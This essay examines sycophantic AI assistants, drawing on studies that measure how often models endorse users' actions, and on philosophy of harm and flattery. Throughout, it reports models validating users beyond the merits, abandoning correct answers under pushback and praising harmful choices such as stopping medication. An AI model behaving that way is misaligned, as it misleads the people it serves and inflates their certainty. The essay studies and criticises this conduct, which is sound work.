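# The moral and epistemic harms of flattering AI to individuals and to liberal democracy

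## What flattering AI is and how common it is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types. They run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a conversation. An assistant is *sycophantic* when it agrees with, praises or validates the user more than the facts or merits support. Computer scientists first studied sycophancy as a problem of accuracy. The concern now is also that people who constantly hear agreement may become surer of themselves without better grounds, treat others worse, and bring the same certainty to politics, where free government depends on citizens and officials being able to find out that they are wrong.

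Flattering AI has four recurring forms. An assistant may agree with a false claim, such as a user's remark that Nice is the capital of France, and build its reply on the mistake. It may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, for instance by apologizing and accepting that seven times eight is 54 after first answering 56. It may praise weak work, for instance by reviewing an essay more kindly once the user mentions having written it. And it may endorse what the user has done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a Reddit user who had left bags of trash on a tree branch because a park had no bins. A human reply explained that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their trash home. OpenAI's model GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

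Cheng and colleagues use the term *social sycophancy* for unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, viewpoint or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a false factual claim. It is harder to detect than factual sycophancy because there is no answer key to check it against. An AI can also flatter users while disagreeing with them, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that the choice was right for them.

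The word "sycophancy" is borrowed from human behavior, where a sycophant flatters to get something. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the human kind with the artificial one. An ambitious employee flatters superiors on purpose, often in front of colleagues who may see through it. An AI assistant's agreement is a by-product of training, goes only from assistant to user, and reaches the user in private, with no bystander to question it. Most researchers now use the word for a pattern in a model's output, regardless of motive.

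### Where tact ends

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a boundary failure between social alignment (politeness, empathy and rapport) and epistemic integrity (fidelity to truth and evidence, and readiness to correct the user). Under its definition, a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply moves toward that cue; and the move compromises epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a premise unexamined, dropping a needed caveat or turning doubt into confidence. A reply can therefore be sycophantic without containing a false statement.

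In one of their examples, a student writes that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is surely clear enough for a top conference. One reply names some strengths and suggests checking whether the introduction motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' objections. Another agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and says the text needs little more work. Both replies are friendly, but only the second is sycophantic under the rule, because it treats an open question as settled without grounds.

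The same distinction applies to comfort. An AI can tell someone who has failed an exam that failing hurts, especially after months of work. That acknowledges a feeling without making a claim about the exam. A reply that also calls the examiner unfair, based only on the user's word, presents a judgment as sympathy. Adapting to a user's style is harder to classify. Matching someone's casual tone is harmless, and Li and colleagues say that stylistic adaptation alone does not count. Simpler wording for a reader who seems to have less schooling may be good teaching, but not if it leaves out a warning the reader needs.

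The rule depends almost entirely on its condition about lost integrity, and applying that condition requires judging what a candid answer would have been. Li and colleagues had three annotators apply the rule to 48 items. Their agreement on the loss of integrity reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on whether the user had given a cue was only 0.46. These results are encouraging for a small trial, but the test is far from settled. The rule also excludes lavish praise that distorts no one's understanding, though most people would call that flattery.

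Specialists disagree about these cases too. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and then surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. A high figure is unsurprising, since all of them had published on sycophancy or a neighboring subject and 47 had written papers in the review. The respondents also rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The group's average ranking was very stable, with giving up a correct answer under pushback at the top, but individual experts' ratings differed widely. The reliability of a single rater was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any expert's ratings could replace any other's.

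Experts recognized deference to a user's *opinions* as flattery whether it was open or subtle. Open agreement received an average rating of 1.13, and quieter means such as selective evidence averaged 1.20. Openness mattered much more when the AI deferred to the user as a *person*. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while softer forms, such as a deferential tone or the omission of feedback that might sting, averaged 0.14, which is practically neutral. So the experts as a group hardly count the gentlest kind of flattery as flattery. Only a handful of the 70 papers deal with it, while 44 deal with AI openly giving in to users on checkable facts.

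Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a standard test that counts how often models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate users and accept their framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues see no contradiction because the two tests measure different behaviors. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that a model is "less sycophantic" unless it specifies which kind of sycophancy.

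### Why training on approval produces agreement

The leading explanation for AI flattery is *preference training*, which adjusts a model to produce the answers that human raters or users prefer. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that it is the primary cause.

A developer starts with a model that can already continue text, has it write two or more replies to the same message, and asks people which one they prefer. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict how well people would like a new reply. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds to produce replies with high predicted scores. This procedure rewards accuracy only to the extent that the raters notice it and like it.

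Even a slight preference for agreement among raters is enough to do damage. Suppose, to simplify, that a reply's score is its quality plus a bonus *b* if it agrees with the user. A model trained hard to maximize this score will agree whenever honest disagreement would improve quality by less than *b*. Even if *b* is small, the model will side with the user in nearly all close cases, which are a large part of what people bring to an adviser.

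In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, and that preference training did not remove this tendency. The next year, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five assistants from three companies and examined the training data. Both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one. This is some of the most direct evidence that models learn sycophancy from the judgments used to train them.

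On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were sharing replies in which the model congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication and praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a promising business. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had raised concerns before the release. OpenAI's account of its mistake is not a controlled experiment, but it is what we would expect if training on users' preferences makes models flatter them.

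In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and this time many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in practice, although any careful definition distinguishes them. Ye and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained models to be warm and empathetic and found that they became substantially more sycophantic. The demand also extends beyond GPT-4o's loyal users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on people, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. A developer that trains on approval and earns money when people come back has two reasons to leave the bonus *b* unchanged.

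### How often assistants flatter

The most detailed measurement of social sycophancy comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested eleven models between March and August 2025. Four were commercial: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other seven came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models anyone may download. The team used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from an advice columnist or a Reddit user;
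- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had answered yes;
- 6,560 sentences that mention a problematic act, from dodging a landlord to copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

On the advice questions, 39% of the human answers that took a clear stance endorsed what the asker had done or meant to do. The average for the eleven models was about 87%, which is about 48 percentage points higher and more than twice the human rate. When the paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This has become the usual summary, but it is misleading because it can be read as a ratio, which would put the models' rate at only 58%.

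The percentages above also make the gap between models and people look larger because they leave out many replies. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, sorted the replies into those that endorsed the action openly, those that endorsed it only by implication, those that did not endorse it, and those that were neutral. The percentages exclude the implicit and neutral replies, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's output and 68% of the human answers. There was a decent reason to exclude them, since two human annotators agreed on 84% of cases when they only had to tell endorsement from its absence, but on 49% when they had to use all four labels. As a share of all replies, open endorsements come to about 25% for the models and 12% for the humans. The models' rate is still about twice the human rate, but the gap falls to some 13 percentage points, and two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B,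 look no more sycophantic than people.

How flattering AI seems also depends on the human answers it is compared with. Popular Reddit comments and newspaper columns come from strangers with no friendship to protect, and a friend might endorse more. Cheng and colleagues say that their human answers probably reflect prevailing American norms and that they are not defining how a model should behave. Some of the models' endorsement on ordinary advice questions may be deserved.

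The Reddit quarrels are useful because the community had found the poster at fault. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases when they could answer only with a verdict, and in 56% when they could write freely. The human rate is zero because the researchers picked only posts with a guilty verdict, and a model that answered at random would clear half of the posters. The 51% figure therefore shows that models miss about half of the wrongdoing that Reddit users see. That figure alone doesn't show whether the models favor the user or misunderstand Reddit's standards. Measuring how often they clear posters whom the community also cleared would help to settle this.

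On the sentences about problematic acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear stance. The rate varied widely between models, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with Gemini at 25%, Claude at 29% and GPT-4o at 67%. Most replies again took no clear stance, so roughly one reply in ten openly endorsed a problematic act. How GPT-5 compares with GPT-4o depends heavily on the measure. GPT-5 endorsed the act in 57% of its clear-stance replies, not far below GPT-4o, but it took a clear stance so rarely that it openly endorsed fewer than a third as many of these acts (284 against 931). On ordinary advice questions, it openly endorsed about twice as many users as GPT-4o did.

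All of these models are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues published newer measurements in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, covering 17 models up to GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They measured only how often a model reversed a judgment to suit the user. They asked a model thirty times whether each of 600 everyday topics, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad, and kept a topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then they started a new conversation in which the user expressed the opposite preference, with no new argument, and checked whether the model reversed its judgment. Across 290,460 replies, the reversal rate ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B, and none of the eight commercial models exceeded 17.5%.

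More capable models, as measured by the LMArena leaderboard, reversed themselves less. The leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, so this result counts against the idea that any model people vote for must be a flatterer. The result is encouraging, but most of the commercial models tested were the cheaper versions, none was a Claude model, and the leading models of autumn 2026 came out after the test. Jiang and colleagues hold that a reversal can only be sycophancy because a stated preference adds no relevant information. That is convincing for civic norms and the environment, where reversals were rare (14% and 7%). But in relationships and consumer choices, what a person prefers is surely part of what makes a choice good for them, so some of the reversals on those topics (32% and 31%) may be sensible advice.

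These tests use prompts that researchers have prepared. For ordinary use, Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's own observational data, in which Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where the user did not push back and 18% of those where the user did. Sycophancy is clearly common, but its rate varies with the model, the question and the definition, from one reply in twenty to more than half.

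### From one flattered user to a democracy

Flattery on this scale would be only a nuisance if it didn't change people. The case that it threatens liberal democracy, meaning government that rests on free elections and is limited by individual rights, law and open criticism, depends on three claims, each building on the last. The first is that validation makes people surer that they are right and less inclined to notice and revise their own errors. The second is that such people deliberate worse about common questions, because they are less willing to exchange reasons with those who disagree. The third is that institutions suffer as a result, since elections, ministries and armies all rely on somebody hearing unwelcome news and acting on it.

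Any of these claims could be true even if the next one is false. Users who know that an assistant praises everybody may give its praise less weight. A person who has become too sure of being right in a quarrel with a sister may still argue about taxes as before. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models bears on the separate question of whether flattery moves people on opposite sides further apart. A government with auditors, a free press and an opposition can withstand a good deal of overconfidence in its members. There is also less evidence for the later claims. Researchers have run randomized experiments on how flattering AI affects individuals, but they have far less evidence on how it affects deliberation. For institutions, they rely mostly on argument and on older cases of flattery by humans.

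## When flattery counts as a harm

Suppose Maya has $40,000 in savings and wants to start a mobile dog-grooming business. Her plan assumes twelve dogs a day at ninety minutes each, which is eighteen hours of work before any driving. She shows it to an AI assistant, which calls the plan excellent and ready to launch. The reply is clearly sycophantic, but whether it harms her depends on what she would have done without it and on what we mean by harm.

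### Harm and wrong

A *harm* leaves someone worse off, while a *wrong* violates what others owe them. A thief who empties Maya's bank account both harms and wrongs her, but either can happen without the other. If a retired groomer reads the plan carefully, misses the problem with the hours and honestly recommends it, his mistake may cost Maya her savings, but he hasn't wronged her. If a friend promises to read the plan, doesn't, and calls it excellent anyway, he has wronged her even if she drops the idea the next morning and loses nothing.

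The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tied the legal sense of harm to human conduct. He wrote that bad luck or a natural event can block a person's interests, but only human beings can "invade" them. An earthquake therefore does enormous harm in the ordinary sense but none in the usual legal sense. An AI assistant is more like an earthquake than a human wrongdoer, but the people who trained, tested and sold it can invade a person's interests. If Maya was wronged by the reply, the company wronged her by offering what looks like an assessment from a product that it trained to please. How serious the wrong is depends on what the company knew and promised. A developer that has measured the tendency and still advertises honest feedback is much more to blame than one that warns users not to rely on praise.

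Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, complain that modern moral theories built on rights or welfare treat flattery as one more kind of deception, bad only when it causes harm or violates a right. They think an ordinary lie damages a person's interests, whereas flattery also traps the person who believes it in a false view of themselves. They point out that people who discover a fraud feel stupid or angry, while people who discover that flattery worked on them feel ashamed.

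Maya's shame suggests a loss that isn't financial, though it doesn't by itself prove a separate kind of harm. She may become worse at forming true beliefs or at holding them with the right confidence, which is an epistemic harm. She may also become worse at judging her own conduct and treating others well, which is a moral harm. Flattery doesn't automatically cause either harm, so each needs evidence.

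### Worse off than what?

Most philosophers who write about harm test for it by a comparison. Hanna gives the standard version in *Harm* (2015), the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. That world is roughly the situation most like the real one except for the event and its effects. Adam Wingårdh attacks such accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), but he too describes them as dominant.

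Asking whether Maya is worse off than she was before is too simple a test of harm, as Northcott (2015) explains in *Harm and Causation*. If someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness, they have harmed you even though you are no worse off than yesterday. Much of the damage from flattery would be of this kind. Maya's plan is no worse after the praise than it was before, but the praise may have kept her from spending the evening fixing it.

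We can't apply the counterfactual test until we say what would have happened without the flattery. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the business would fail and lose the whole $40,000, so the only uncertainty is whether Maya starts it.

| What Maya hears | Chance that she invests | Expected loss | Extra loss due to the flattering reply, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls the plan excellent | 70% | $28,000 | – |
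| No advice at all | 50% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| A neutral chatbot lists points for and against | 40% | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| A candid friend points out the eighteen hours | 10% | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| An excited brother-in-law urges her on | 90% | $36,000 | −$8,000 |

The assistant's reply is the same in every row. It costs Maya money compared with no advice, and three times as much compared with a candid friend's advice. Compared with the brother-in-law's advice, it saves her $8,000.

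Northcott builds this dependence into his definition. For him, a claim of harm always has the form "*c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**", where *e* leaves the person worse off than *e\** would have. Here *c* is the flattering reply, *c\** is the alternative we compare it with, and *e* and *e\** are their respective results for Maya. The same reply can therefore harm her relative to one alternative but not another. Once we fix the alternative, whether she would have done better is a matter of fact, not opinion. But two people who seem to disagree about how bad flattering AI is may only be comparing it with different alternatives.

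We also have to choose which outcome to measure. Northcott discusses an example that the philosopher Matthew Hanser took from the television show *The Six Million Dollar Man*, whose hero shatters his legs and receives bionic ones that run faster. The accident harms him if we measure over the following week but benefits him over the following decade. With flattery, the benefit usually comes first and the harm later. Maya has a pleasant evening, but her account is empty by spring. Dollars are also a crude measure, since losing $40,000 would ruin Maya but only annoy a rich investor.

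If we judged flattery against the candid friend we would want as an adviser, almost everything would count as a harm. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys his friend Robin a set of golf clubs and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet Batman hasn't harmed him. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, gives a case closer to flattery. You cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but if you hadn't, you would have taken her out for a meal and made her even happier. The standard test counts an act as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, so it absurdly implies that your kind words harmed her.

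The standard test can also miss real harms. Immerman discusses a man who chokes a philosopher in a rage and who, without his anger-management training, would have dismembered him. Under the standard test, the choking was harmless because the victim would otherwise have fared worse. A technology company could similarly argue that it would otherwise have released an even more flattering model. Immerman instead proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. Under this test, the company's excuse fails and the kind words are not a harm.

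Anyone who says that AI flattery harms its users can reasonably be asked to show, at a minimum, that the flattering reply was "worse than nothing", which is harder than it looks. Immerman is concerned with harm all things considered, so everything useful in a reply counts in its favor. If the assistant praises Maya's plan and also finds her a much better job, she may come out ahead even though the praise did damage. For an adviser, though, the standard seems too lenient. A doctor who misses an obvious tumor during an examination may leave the patient no worse off than no examination would have, but we still blame the doctor, because doctors owe their patients competent examinations. It is therefore best to compare the reply with silence when deciding whether it harmed Maya, and with what a candid adviser would have said when deciding whether someone wronged her.

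However, if the assistant hadn't answered, Maya might have shown the plan to her sister, a bookkeeper who would have noticed the eighteen hours. Maya would then have received candid advice, and the harm would be $24,000 rather than $8,000. The size of the harm therefore depends a good deal on whether AI replaces a human adviser or nobody.

Experimenters also have to choose what to compare flattery with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant that supported the user's views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies added a challenging assistant that offered counterarguments. All three assistants had identical instructions on tone and format. The researchers preferred the neutral comparison because being challenged may have effects of its own. If an experiment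 compares flattery only with challenge, we can't tell whether a difference in results comes from harm done by the flattery or from a benefit of being challenged.

The comparison is much harder for institutions. A parliament has no well-being, so harming it can only mean making it do its work worse than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe the same country over the same period both with and without flattering AI, so any claim that AI flattery has harmed a democracy depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it.

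### Can something without intentions flatter?

The classic guide to recognizing flattery is *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend"), by the Greek essayist Plutarch, who wrote around AD 100. Plutarch warns that the dangerous flatterer is sober, busy and serious, and doesn't seem to flatter at all. He has little interest in the hanger-on who praises his host to get dinner. He compares separating the dangerous flatterer from a friend to cleaning wheat of wild seeds of the same size. Praise doesn't distinguish the two, because good friends praise too.

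A flatterer and a friend differ in how they behave over time. Plutarch writes that the flatterer will do anything to be agreeable, while the friend does what he ought and so is "oftentimes agreeable and oftentimes disagreeable". He also advises examining a friend before we need him, as we examine a coin before we need to spend it.

Maya can use both of these tests without knowing how the assistant works. She can first submit a plan she knows is hopeless. She can also submit her own plan twice, in separate conversations, once as hers and once as a competitor's. If the assistant praises both versions, it may just be a poor judge of plans, but if it praises only hers, it is responding to whose plan it is. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* applies the same idea to questions of fact. It tests a model on each question with and without a wrong belief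 attributed to the user, and counts the additional errors when the belief is included. Ordinary ignorance affects both versions equally, so it doesn't add to this count.

It is less clear that such output counts as flattery. Eylon and Heyd define flattery by its purpose: the flatterer praises someone excessively to win that person's favor. Something that has no purposes can't flatter in this sense. But their explanation of why flattery is worthless doesn't require a conscious purpose. They argue that flattery is to compliments as lying is to assertions. Even a flatterer who happens to be right gives the listener no knowledge, since he would have said the same thing if it were false and useful to him. They add in a note that a flatterer who is unaware of his own motives is unreliable in a similar way. This describes Maya's assistant well. If it would have called almost any plan of hers excellent,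 she would have learned nothing from that praise, even if her plan was excellent.

It also matters whose purpose the praise serves. Eylon and Heyd distinguish the manipulative flatterer, who wants a favor, from the obsequious one, who wants attention and affection. The assistant fits neither description very well, since it needs no favors and, as far as anyone can show, no affection. But the company that makes it wants Maya to come back. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval without checking what this encourages is careless. If it learns that flattery keeps subscribers and leaves the flattery in for that reason, it is using the software to flatter them and is a flatterer in the full sense.

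*On Bullshit* (2005), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describes a related kind of speech, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that chatbot output is bullshit in at least a "soft" sense, meaning speech without concern for the truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and it is much more doubtful that a chatbot can attempt anything.

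One objection is that not caring is itself an attitude, so a machine with no attitudes can no more be indifferent to the truth than a thermometer can. Another is that developers also train their models to answer correctly, and much of what assistants write does track the truth. This second objection is a good reply to the claim about chatbots in general, but it doesn't help much with flattery. When an assistant's verdict on a plan depends on what the user hopes to hear, and would have been the same whatever the plan contained, "bullshit" is a fair description of the verdict, even if the assistant has no attitudes.

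### Sycophancy as an artificial vice

In a February 2026 paper in *AI and Ethics*, the philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits use Aristotle to explain what is wrong with sycophantic AI. In the passage that Eylon and Heyd quote from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats friendliness as a mean between two faults. Someone who is too pleasant is obsequious if he has no further aim and a flatterer if he seeks his own advantage, while someone who isn't pleasant enough is quarrelsome. Turner and Eisikovits call AI sycophancy an *artificial vice*. The phrase is easiest to understand as a stable pattern of excessive pleasantness, like that of a person with the vice, but with no character behind it.

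Accounts of the view differ on whether the AI itself flatters. According to Turner's abstract for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, AI sycophancy can take both obsequious and flattering forms. A summary of the paper, *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), assigns obsequiousness to the AI and flattery to the companies that profit from it. The summary's division is more convincing because Aristotle's flatterer seeks his own advantage, and only the companies clearly have one to seek.

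An Aristotelian might object to the whole idea, because for Aristotle a vice involves feeling and choice, and a language model may have neither. Turner and Eisikovits can answer that we often describe character by conduct. Ward, Yang and colleagues take this approach to language models in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treating truthfulness and sycophancy as qualities that can appear as consistent patterns of behavior.

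The account has more trouble with consistency, since Gemini had opposite rankings on two tests of sycophancy. If a vice is a stable trait, there may be several artificial vices here, and a model can have one without the others.

Whether agreeableness is excessive also depends on what the assistant is for. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that virtue is always relative to an end, and that people mostly assign the ends of present systems, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. Calling Maya's plan excellent is a serious defect in an assistant offered as an adviser, but it wouldn't be a defect in a toy made to give compliments. Aristotle explains how dispositions form and go wrong, but not what an AI assistant should aim at.

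By this standard the reply to Maya was faulty as soon as it appeared, whether or not she ever bought a van. The idea of artificial vice is therefore useful for criticizing a product before anyone has been hurt. But showing that the reply had this vice doesn't show that it harmed Maya, which requires evidence about what happened to her. Turner and Eisikovits are pessimistic about a cure. Turner's abstract calls the problem "uniquely intractable" and traces it to the human bias toward validation. Jiang and colleagues, however, measured wide differences between models in one form of sycophancy. Since the developers all work with the same human biases, these differences give some reason to doubt that the problem is intractable, at least for that form.

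### The argument from preference

The most natural defense of flattering AI is that people want it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People like validation.
2. They choose assistants that give it to them.
3. What competent adults choose for themselves benefits them, or at least doesn't harm them.
4. So flattering AI doesn't harm the people who use it.

Good evidence supports the first premise, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones. But people seem to like praise less when they can't believe it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, people preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones only some of the time, and many users ridiculed GPT-4o's praise of absurd business ideas.

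This is a problem for the second premise, because choosing something normally involves knowing roughly what it is. Eylon and Heyd argue that flattery succeeds only if the listener takes it for an honest compliment. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that participants couldn't tell sycophantic replies from objective ones and found both equally neutral. In one example, a user asked about having spent two years deceiving a girlfriend by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered in measured, almost clinical language that the behavior seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship, without any gushing that might have put the user on guard.

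If Maya mistakes the assistant's praise for an assessment, she didn't get what she chose. Her satisfaction with the reply doesn't show that she wanted flattery, just as a shopkeeper's satisfaction with a forged banknote doesn't show that he wanted a forgery. However, the finding may not apply to people who use an assistant for months, because they may learn to recognize its habits in a way that participants in a short experiment can't.

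Some people also know they are being flattered and want it anyway. George Bernard Shaw wrote that what really flatters a man is "that you think him worth flattering", and Eylon and Heyd accept that someone can see through a courtier's compliments and still enjoy the attention. That pleasure should be weaker with an AI that praises everybody. But many of the users who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o had heard a lot about its tendency to flatter, so the second premise is probably true of them.

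Their knowledge doesn't settle the third premise, because consent can prevent a wrong without preventing a harm. A smoker who understands the risks has no complaint against the friend who hands him a cigarette, but smoking it still damages his lungs. Defenders of the premise can reply that well-being consists in getting what one wants, so nobody else is entitled to call the result a harm. The usual answer is that well-being depends on *considered* preferences, meaning those a person would have with the relevant facts and time to think. Suppose Maya learns that twelve dogs take eighteen hours, and that the assistant praised a deliberately hopeless plan just as warmly. If she would then wish that it had told her, her considered preference was for candor, even though she wanted praise at the time.

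Most people in Maya's position would surely wish that, and the shame people feel on discovering flattery suggests the same. But there is little direct evidence on how often people's immediate and considered preferences about AI differ. Ratings and return visits measure immediate preferences. A better test would be to show people what the assistant had left out and then ask which reply they would rather have received. The idea of a considered preference is also easy to abuse, since a critic can always claim that people would want something else if they thought harder. That is a step toward paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Calling something a harm also doesn't by itself justify banning it.

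Using an assistant can also change a user's preferences. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that the effects of sycophantic AI on human contact develop over time. If flattery gradually makes the alternatives less enjoyable, a user's continued choice of the flattering assistant is poor evidence that it was good for her from the start.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to people who choose for themselves. The girlfriend in Schneier's example made no such choice, and a brother who lent Maya half of the money would not have made one either.

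The remaining argument is fairly modest. An adult has a strong claim that flattery does her no harm if she knows the assistant flatters, enjoys it on reflection and risks nobody else's interests. Maya meets none of these conditions if she believes the praise and has borrowed from her brother.

### In defense of innocent flattery

Flattery has had defenders, and they have a point. In Erasmus's *In Praise of Folly* (1511), the speaker, Folly herself, credits flattery with comforting the sad, cheering the sick and keeping lovers together. Her views aren't necessarily all Erasmus's own. But even Folly distinguishes her good-natured flattery from the treacherous kind that ruins its victims.

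Eylon and Heyd discuss a similar distinction in Thomas Aquinas, who held that flattery is usually a slight sin because it comes from a mere craving to please or from need. It becomes a grave sin when the flatterer praises a sin, intends to injure, or gives someone an occasion for sin, even without meaning to. Eylon and Heyd think he is too lenient, since flattery replaces friendship with a fake. But his attention to the consequences of praise is useful for judging harm, especially where no one intends anything.

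A man whose mother has just died asks a friend whether he should have visited her more often. The friend says he did all he could, which may not be quite true. But nothing he can now do for his mother depends on the answer, and he is probably better off than if the friend had said nothing. By Immerman's test the remark is harmless, and most people would call it kind. If his father were still alive and waiting for a visit, the same remark could do harm, because it might make the man less likely to go.

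Beginners are another good case. A child who has just struggled through her first piano piece may practice tomorrow if someone says it was lovely and give up if someone lists her mistakes. Plutarch, himself a critic of flatterers, would agree with much of this. He compares frankness to a medicine that causes useless suffering when given at the wrong time, and warns that untimely blame drives people toward the flatterer. He also thinks well-timed praise makes later criticism easier to bear, because we trust that someone who is glad to commend "blames only when he must".

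Plutarch's point depends on criticism coming later, and an assistant that praises the first piece and the fiftieth in the same words never supplies it. Encouragement seldom requires saying anything false. An assistant could truthfully tell Maya that she has researched her prices well and that she should redo the schedule before spending any money. Many defenses of flattery are really defenses of tact, which Eylon and Heyd describe as leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment. Tact is a virtue when the unsaid thing can wait. A month earlier, when Maya had only mentioned that she might like to work with dogs, "what a lovely idea" would have done her no harm and might have encouraged her to work out the hours. Now that she is about to buy a van, the same words give her a reason to stop checking her plan.

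## How validation produces unearned certainty

Maya thinks her dog-grooming plan has about an even chance of being good. Then she asks an AI assistant, which calls it excellent. The more often the assistant also praises bad plans, the less its praise should raise her confidence.

Take a candid adviser who approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones (these rates, like the others in the example, are invented). Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, Maya should multiply her odds by the ratio of the two rates:

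odds after approval = odds before approval × (approval rate for good plans ÷ approval rate for bad plans)

Her odds start at 1 to 1, and multiplying them by the ratio, 90 ÷ 20, raises them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. A flatterer might approve 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones. The ratio is then about 1.12, so the flatterer's approval should raise her probability only from 50% to about 53%.

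| What Maya hears | How probable a good plan is if the adviser is candid | How probable it is if the adviser is a flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 82% | 53% |
| Three independent approvals | 99% | 58% |
| One rejection | 11% | 25% |

### Misled or merely uninformed

Suppose Maya takes the flatterer for a candid adviser. One approval raises her confidence to 82% when she has grounds for only 53%, and three approvals raise it to about 99% if she counts them as independent. They probably aren't independent, because an assistant that overlooked the eighteen-hour day once is likely to overlook it again. Flattery has *misled* her into misjudging the source and counting one opinion three times.

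If she knows that the assistant praises nearly everything, she stays at 53%, which is the right degree of confidence. The flattery hasn't misled her, but it hasn't helped her decide whether to buy the van.

If a hundred people were in her position, half of them with good plans, and all followed the candid adviser, 85 would make the right choice, because 45 would go ahead with good plans and 40 would drop bad ones. If they all followed the flatterer, only 55 would choose correctly, barely better than the 50 we'd expect from tossing coins. The flatterer would approve 90 plans. Users who thought it was candid would expect about 74 of those to be good, but only 47 or 48 would be.

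Both losses are epistemic harms, but each is measured against a different alternative. A user misled by the praise is worse off than if the assistant had said nothing, because she would then have stayed 50% confident and had a reason to keep checking. A user who sees through the praise is worse off only compared with asking a candid adviser instead.

Warnings about flattery can therefore prevent the first loss without affecting the second. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users seem to discount praise to some extent, but discounting recovers information only if the praise still varies with the merits. A student can subtract two points if an assistant adds two to every essay's grade, but if it gives every essay a nine, she can't learn anything from the grade. A flatterer's rare criticism, however, deserves attention. In the example, it should halve Maya's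 confidence, though she would hear it for only one plan in ten.

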